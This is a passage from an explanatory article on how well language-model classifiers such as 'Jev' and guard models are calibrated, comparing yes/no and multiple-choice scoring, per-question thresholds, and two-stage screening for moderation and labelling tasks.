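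That score is the probability of "unsafe" if half of all messages are unsafe. If only 1% of a platform's messages are unsafe, the developer should subtract 4.6 from the logit, which lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.16. Other guard models trained on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples need the same kind of correction, even if that isn't obvious from their design.

Across several benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict directly. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer wrong predictions with more than 90% confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, its average F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for the largest Qwen3Guard model. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, so a developer who can choose a new threshold may prefer it. These benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of unsafe texts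 than most platforms, so neither model's calibration error would be the same on ordinary traffic.

Tang and Zheng's review contains two examples of poor calibration in Jev. In a study of police crash reports, Jev's average probability was 4.8%, although only 2.7% of the answers were yes. Recalibration on separate data reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. In a study that used Jev to detect misbehaviour by AI systems, the calibration error was 4.7% across all benchmarks combined, but the median for individual benchmarks was 16.8%. Jev's scores were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the combined figure.

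### Are yes/no questions better calibrated than lists?

Two studies favour separate questions. Tang and Zheng report that Li's *KITE* (2026), which uses Jev to simulate how a population would respond in experiments, compared a Choice question with one yes/no question per option. The yes/no probabilities were much better calibrated after Li rescaled them to add up to one. Rescaling makes each score depend on the other options in the list again, although the original yes/no answers do not.

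*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Jev's answers with known probabilities. Yes/no questions averaged 0.918 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, and Choice did worse. When an option's true probability was 0.5 or more, Choice tended to give it a very high score.

The evidence against separate yes/no scores comes from *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, in which Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets. Its Choice probabilities had a calibration error of 2.8%. The error for yes/no questions was 5.2% on datasets with one question per text and 16.8% on datasets with one question for each of many labels.

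In the datasets with many labels, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the answers were yes. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that usually only one or two of 28 emotions apply. Answering separately is also what keeps a label's score stable when the list changes.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. In a population experiment, the correct answer is a distribution, such as 60% of people choosing one option and 40% another, so a Choice score close to one for the more popular option is wrong. Deußer and colleagues mostly used questions with one correct answer, where a score close to one is right if the model is nearly always correct.

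Jev's yes/no scores were still informative about which labels applied. On UNFAIR-ToS, a collection of terms of service with eight types of unfair clause, a text that contained a given type of clause outscored one that didn't 99.4% of the time. The problem was the usual threshold of 0.5. Deußer and colleagues used 1,000 other examples to choose a separate threshold for each question, with the following results.

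| Task | F1 with a threshold of 0.5 | F1 with chosen thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 28 emotions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Toxic messages | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Void clauses in German contracts | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best thresholds were mostly high, with a median of 0.86 for the emotions and 0.85 for jailbreak attempts. For the German contracts, 0.5 was already the best threshold, but Jev often failed to distinguish void clauses from valid ones, which no threshold can fix.

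A threshold can be too high. On a small set of prompt injections, Jev raised no false alarms at 0.5 but found only half the attacks, even though it ranked attacks above harmless texts 98% of the time. A lower threshold would probably have found more. *TypedBench* (2026) found that the same model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and recommends recalibrating separately for each model, type of question and individual question.

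A low average error can also hide inaccurate scores in the range where thresholds usually lie. In Munot's tests, the error for yes/no questions was only 3 to 9 percentage points overall, but 8 to 18 points for scores above 0.1. The overall error is lower because most labels on a list are wrong and get a score close to zero, which is easy to get right. Developers should therefore check calibration near their threshold, not only on average.

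Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave every answer a score equal to its average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers would get the same score. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites a test on Indonesian regional languages in which Jev's calibration error did not increase, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

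### What comparison adds

A model gets information from comparing options that it doesn't get from separate yes/no questions. In tests by Rajput and colleagues, replacing Jev's Choice question with yes/no questions lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Long lists of labels are especially difficult. Šuppa and Kopčan asked Jev a yes/no question about each of 737 cyberattack techniques. The highest-scoring technique was correct for 44% of texts, compared with 77% for a model trained on the task. Jev rounds its scores to two decimals, so many of the techniques must have tied. When the task was to label sentences in medical abstracts, with only six labels, yes/no questions matched the trained model, with an F1 of 0.91.

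Comparing an answer with alternatives can also improve its calibration. DINCO, a method from 2025, has a language model generate alternatives to its answer and give a separate confidence for each one. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers, including the original. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to one birthplace for a writer, 70% to a second and 50% to a third. The total is 200%, so the confidence in the first falls to 40%. If the alternatives had received only 5% each, it would have risen to 89%.

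The method detects a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, which a single yes/no question can't reveal. But it makes the score depend on the list of alternatives, and two wordings of the same alternative would count twice unless the method detects duplicates. The alternatives must also exclude each other, as a writer's possible birthplaces do. A message can be both a threat and an insult, so high confidence in both labels doesn't indicate an error.

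### Screening first, then choosing

A hybrid system can use yes/no scores to remove implausible labels, then a Choice question to compare the rest. TypeSafe's two-stage method for Jev's long lists is similar.

The first step limits the accuracy of the whole system. If the correct label passes the screen 97% of the time and Choice then picks it 90% of the time, the system is right about 87% of the time. The screen's threshold should therefore be low, since the second step can reject a wrong label but can't restore a missing one.

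Šuppa and Kopčan used comparisons in both steps for a list of 352 relations between people, places and things, which exceeds Jev's limit of 255 options. They asked about each half of the list, then asked a final question about the labels chosen from the two halves. Jev's F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the trained model. The result doesn't show how much of the gap came from splitting the list, but with this method, whether a label reaches the final question can depend on which other labels are in its half. Screening with yes/no scores avoids this problem.

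The forum could use the two kinds of score for different decisions. It would use the yes/no score for "threat" to decide whether to hide a message, and a Choice question among the labels that passed the screen to decide which team reviews it. Adding "recipe" would affect neither decision for most threats, because "recipe" would fail the screen. Adding "intimidation" could change which team reviews the message, but not whether the forum hides it.

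This works only if the screen uses a fixed threshold. If the screen instead kept the five highest-scoring labels, "intimidation" could replace another label on the shortlist, and the remaining labels' Choice scores could also change.
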